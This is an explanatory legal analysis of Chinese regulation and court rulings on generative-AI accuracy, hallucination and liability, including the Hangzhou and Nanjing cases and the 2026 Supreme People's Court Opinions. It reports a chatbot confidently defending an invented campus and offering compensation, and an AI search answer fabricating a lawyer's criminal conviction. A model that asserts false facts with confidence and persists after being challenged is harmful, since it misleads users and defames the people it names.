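Neither study proves that the Interim Measures caused the refusals. Pan and Xu observed existing models, and differences in training data or engineering may explain part of the gap. They tested two alternative explanations. If Chinese-language training data were the main cause, switching to English should remove most of the gap, but language mattered less than where the model came from. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also do badly on less sensitive topics, but the gap shrank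 considerably on 30 such questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused least, although its academic origins may explain that. Liu and colleagues also warn that differences by country of origin can reflect training data, architecture and the developer's choices as well as regulation.

Lack of knowledge is not the whole explanation either. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some of the same subjects in Chinese. It also found factual errors in 34 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese answers, though from only 32 questions. Outside politics, refusals can be rare. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions, usually because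 the source text mentioned a Chinese leader.

Regulation plausibly caused much of this, since the CAC has reported that companies tightened their filters. If so, the relevant rules are those on prohibited content. The accuracy duty gives a provider no reason to call Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist, but the prescribed tests might not catch the error.

### Is accuracy too narrow a target?

In a law thesis at the University of Glasgow, Xu argues that hallucination is a distinct legal problem and that neither China nor the European Union has a rule aimed specifically at it. Xu defines hallucination to include misleading and fabricated content as well as factual errors, and stresses that models present all of it confidently. An accuracy rule deals poorly with this confidence. If a chatbot is right 95 times out of 100 and sounds equally sure every time, the user cannot tell which five answers to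 check. Raising the number to 97 does not solve that problem and may lead people to check less.

The harm from an error also depends on what people do with it. Xu cites a lawyer in the United States who was fined 5,000 dollars in 2023 after relying on six precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The same inventions might have done no harm in casual conversation. Xu also counts harm to society, such as false information about voting procedures, which individual users may not notice. On this view, a law should cover a model's whole life, from design and training to use and monitoring. Xu finds that Chinese regulation concentrates on design, monitoring and later revision.

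There is still a good case for the narrower target. A regulator can much more easily check whether a provider has added a search tool or a fact-checking step than whether users trust its chatbot too much. Xu considers China's approach more practical to implement than the EU's broader one. Some measures also help with several problems. Looking up sources, for example, can prevent both invented citations and wrong dates. Chinese rules also do not rely on accuracy alone, since under the technical requirements, providers must disclose their service's limitations where users can easily see them.

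A wider duty would also carry a political risk, because "misleading" is open to broader interpretation than "inaccurate", and the CAC, which would interpret it, also polices political speech. The main advantage of a narrow target, however, is that a regulator can measure it. The national standard does not require assessors to measure how often an ordinary chatbot is wrong, but they could do so with a few hundred factual questions with undisputed answers, such as the current addresses of universities.

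## How courts have applied the accuracy duty

Courts have dealt with wrong answers more directly than regulators have, because users and people defamed by a chatbot can sue over them. The first such lawsuit in China concerned a university campus.

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about admissions at a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (*Zhejiang Fazhibao*, 2026) identifies the college as a vocational college in Yunnan. Liang, whose younger sibling was applying to university, called the chatbot a liar, according to 环球网's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元*. The chatbot still said the campus was real, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. It acknowledged the error only after he gave it the college's official admissions information. On 25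 July he sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan. He lost, and neither side appealed.

Sources give different dates for the judgment. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, gives January 2026, while Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* implies December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, also gives December. It cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had taken effect, which rules out January. The January date probably comes from the press, which was still calling the ruling recent late that month.

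### Why Liang lost

Liang argued that the company had to honour the chatbot's offer. Song and Wu (2026) give the court's reasons for rejecting this argument in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the *People's Court Daily*. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot form a binding intention of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model as a tool for making offers, and had never indicated that it would stand by whatever the model generated. The court also thought that social custom did not yet entitle a user to rely on a randomly generated promise. All but the first of these reasons depend on the facts, so a shop that sets up its chatbot to grant refunds would find it harder to refuse a refund the chatbot had promised.

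The court then had to decide whether Liang needed to show that the company was at fault for the error. Under Chinese product law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without fault, which is called strict liability. The court classified the chatbot as a service, as the Interim Measures do, and applied Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, which requires fault. The label alone is weak support for this choice, because the agencies chose it for administrative rules, not for deciding who pays compensation. The court also reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use and no workable inspection standard, that the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that information. It added that strict liability might hold back the industry. The point about inspection is fair, although regulators could change this by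 adding a factual test to the national standard.

Liang said that because of the error he missed a chance to apply and bore the cost of checking the facts and pursuing his claim. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money or opportunity without injury to a person's body, property or reputation. The court held that causing such a loss is not in itself unlawful. Liang therefore had to show that the company had breached a duty of care, and the court described three such duties.

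A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits, which does not include a description of a nonexistent campus. The provider must also warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and when a question involves someone's safety or property, the warning must appear at the right moment. The court considered the company's notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface sufficient.

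The third duty is to use the industry's usual techniques for making answers more accurate, and the court gave retrieval-augmented generation as an example. The system first searches web pages or a database for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then take a campus address from the college's website instead of reconstructing it from patterns in its training data. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong page or the model departs from the passages, and Liang's chatbot invented a campus even though it had this technique.

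The court nevertheless found no fault. According to CTILS, the court read Article 4(5), the accuracy clause, as a duty to take measures rather than to guarantee error-free results. The court considered it technically infeasible to check every answer to an unlimited range of questions. The court's reading contradicts Abiri and Huang's earlier argument that liability under the Measures depends on outcomes.

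The standard of care is still rather low. A general chatbot need only be as reliable as the market average, so a provider can meet the duty even if the whole industry is careless. The court does expect the standard to change with the technology. It also counted the company's completed filing in the company's favour, although the filing tests barely measure factual accuracy.

In comments printed with Song and Wu's report, Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao distinguishes the duty on prohibited content from the duty on accuracy. He considers the first a duty of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates any prohibited content. He considers the second a duty of conduct, which requires more or less of a provider depending on the available technology and the effects of the content. Cheng seems to go further than the court on prohibited content, since under his view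 a provider that reviewed content strictly but missed something would still be at fault.

Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He gave no evidence of an actual loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply, so there was no causal link. The court therefore did not need to discuss care to decide the case. Its discussion is influential, but a first-instance judgment does not bind other Chinese courts, and the full text was still unpublished in February 2026.

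### The Nanjing defamation case

In September 2024, a Nanjing lawyer, Mr Li, noticed that Baidu's search engine was suggesting queries about his supposed conviction and release from prison. On 30 September, the search page's AI answer falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years for causing an explosion, and displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (Red Star News, 2026) reports that the same feature had correctly answered a differently worded question, saying there was no sign that he had ever been in prison.

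Baidu argued on appeal that its model had matched his photograph to a source about someone with the same name. Red Star News describes a screenshot in which the answer links to a judgment in an explosion case under that name. The *People's Court Daily* (2026), in *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责*, instead says the sentence was invented and not based on any real judgment. If Baidu is right, retrieval contributed to the error here by finding a document about the wrong man, whereas in Hangzhou it helped clear the company.

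Li demanded deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan. Baidu replied that hallucinations were unforeseeable at that stage of the technology and that the principle of "technical neutrality" protected it. A district court found that Baidu had defamed Li, but found nothing unlawful in the search suggestions. It ordered a written apology. It did not order deletion, because Baidu had already removed the answer, and it refused damages because Li had not proved his losses. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in a decision that was public by May 2026. The appeal court held that an AI answer is "content output", unlike the links of a traditional search engine, and that a provider owes a higher duty of review for information it processes and publishes itself.

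Baidu apologised only after Li asked the court to enforce the order, and has applied for a retrial. In its apology, Baidu again said that hallucinations were hard to avoid. By September 2026, its chatbot no longer answered any questions about Li, though it answered a reporter's questions about other lawyers. Li objected that this also affects people who share his name.

Before the ruling, Xu Wei (2025) argued in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that apologies do not suit AI cases, and that providers should send a correction to users who saw the content. A correction would have been more useful to Li than a letter of apology, which does not reach the people who saw the false answer.

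### Why the outcomes differed

The cases differ mainly in the kind of harm. Chinese law protects reputation as a right in itself, and the Nanjing court could infer that a public accusation of a serious crime would make people think less of Li. Liang had to prove a financial loss and could not. Li could not prove one either and received no money, so he might have done no better than Liang if he had sued only for lost business.

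The courts also saw the two services differently. The Nanjing court treated the search page as a public space and Baidu as a publisher, whereas Liang's chatbot had replied to him in a conversation. *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (*Workers' Daily*, 2026) explains the outcomes by how much control each provider had and how deeply it processed the information. This is only partly convincing, because both systems composed their own text in response to a query. The explanation works better for a copyright case described in *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？* (*Qilu Evening News*), in which an AI search engine had shown a third party's link to pirated television series. The operator was not liable because it had displayed material from public web pages, could not have detected the infringement automatically and acted once it knew.

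Li's complaints may also have counted against Baidu, but accounts of them conflict. The *People's Court Daily* reports that he sent a lawyer's letter after seeing the answer and that the company did nothing. Red Star News, citing the judgment, dates the letter to 27 September, three days before the answer, and says Baidu replied to his complaints by telephone and email. Li says the false material kept reappearing. In either version, the courts based their finding mainly on what Baidu's system produced.

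Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, thinks a provider should foresee the danger of answers about criminal records and check them against reliable sources. This is more practical than checking every answer, because a provider can recognise a question about a named person's conviction before it knows whether the answer is true.

### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions on AI disputes (*最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 2026), 24 articles of guidance for lower courts. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document and create no new law, but carry considerable practical authority.

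Article 3 makes fault the default basis for liability, as in Hangzhou, unless a statute presumes fault, which the defendant must then disprove, or imposes liability without fault. To judge fault, courts should consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, and how serious and widespread its risks are. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far users could foresee and control the damage. The standard therefore varies with the service, as it does under Article 4(5).

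Article 7 applies when a model generates content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, the rights Chinese law attaches to the person. If the victim notifies the provider and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as no longer generating the content, it is liable for the harm. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the victim's real identity. A user who maliciously prompts a model to produce such content is liable too. (Users who publish false AI text without checking it can also be liable, as the Beijing Internet Court (2026) held in *AI生成不是免责事由*.)

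The court adapted this rule from the "safe harbour" for websites that carry other people's posts. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said it did so because providers cannot predict and screen every output but can act once they know of a problem (*最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, *Beijing News*, 2026). In urgent cases, Article 8 lets a victim ask for an injunction, which courts can issue against AI providers (*最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, *China Youth Daily*, 2026).

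Providers may sometimes have to act before they receive a notice. *技术不是“免责牌”* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, during drafting, the court's judicial committee did not rule out liability for providers that ignore obvious infringement. That liability would rest on Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers websites that know, or should know, that a user is infringing someone's rights. The Opinions contain no such article, and Article 1197 is an awkward fit for hallucinations because often no user has done anything wrong.

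### Would Baidu still lose?

Under Article 7, much would depend on when Li sent his letter. If he sent it after seeing the false answer and Baidu did nothing, Baidu would be liable. If he sent it three days before seeing the answer, it could hardly have contained evidence of it. He might have warned Baidu about the false link between his name and a conviction, but the courts found the search suggestions lawful. Baidu says it dealt with the answer after receiving the court papers. If those papers were the first proper notice and Baidu acted promptly, it would not be liable under Article 7.

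Li could still rely on the general rule of fault in Article 3. Article 7 does not state that a provider is liable only after notice, and a court could find it careless to put a man's photograph beside an unverified criminal record. In *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (*Legal Daily*, 2026), Xu Minchuan argued that the safe harbour did not protect Baidu because Baidu had generated new false content instead of passing on someone else's. But the Supreme People's Court has since extended the safe harbour to this kind of content. If a court could easily find fault without notice, the notice rule would give providers very little protection.

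The Nanjing court could therefore reach the same result, but given the chronology in its judgment, it would need a firmer finding that Baidu should have foreseen this particular danger. Liang's case would probably end the same way. An error about a campus infringes no personality right, so Article 7 would not apply, and he would again have to prove fault and loss.

### Should providers be liable without fault?

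Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove fault, which outsiders can rarely do because the company holds the training records, logs and test results. The company also earns money from the service and can spread the cost of accidents across all its users. If it had to pay for every harmful error, it would have reason to use better safeguards than its competitors, whereas under the Hangzhou standard it may do no more than match them.

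In comments published with Song and Wu's report, Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division, rejects strict liability because an ordinary product has a fixed form and known limits, while a model generates a new answer to each open-ended instruction. Xiao also fears a "chilling effect" if courts impose heavy liability while the technology is young. The Supreme People's Court gave much the same reason for its default rule. According to Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the fear of hindering innovation was the main point of dispute during drafting.

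Strict liability poses a real danger to innovation, but one that is easy to exaggerate. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove fault but would still have to prove harm and causation, so Liang would have lost under it as well. Companies would mainly pay for serious, provable injuries. Presumed fault would be milder, since a careful provider could still escape liability by showing what it had done. But a court cannot adopt either rule for chatbots on its own, because Article 3 requires a basis in statute. The Opinions do make proof easier by allowing a court to accept one side's claims about records if the other side holds them and refuses without good reason to produce them.

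### Advice that causes injury

Neither ruling settles what happens when someone follows a chatbot's medical or psychological advice and is seriously hurt. The Hangzhou court indicated that services for health care, counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special protective measures, but it did not have to apply them. CTILS considers it an open question which extra safeguards minors, the elderly and mentally vulnerable users need.

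Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug and the user takes it. The harm is clear and not purely economic, but it is harder to decide whether the user's choice to trust the answer breaks the causal link and whether a general warning on the welcome page is enough. The Hangzhou ruling suggests that a general warning is not enough, because a question involving personal safety calls for a warning at that moment.

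Article 7's notice rule fits such a case poorly. It could apply on a literal reading, because the Civil Code counts life and health among the personality rights, but a patient cannot notify the provider before taking the drug. Article 3 fits better because it lets a court weigh the risk and the precautions taken before the harm. The Opinions also treat AI products separately from generative services, so a medical device with a built-in model might still come under strict product liability even though a chatbot giving the same advice does not.
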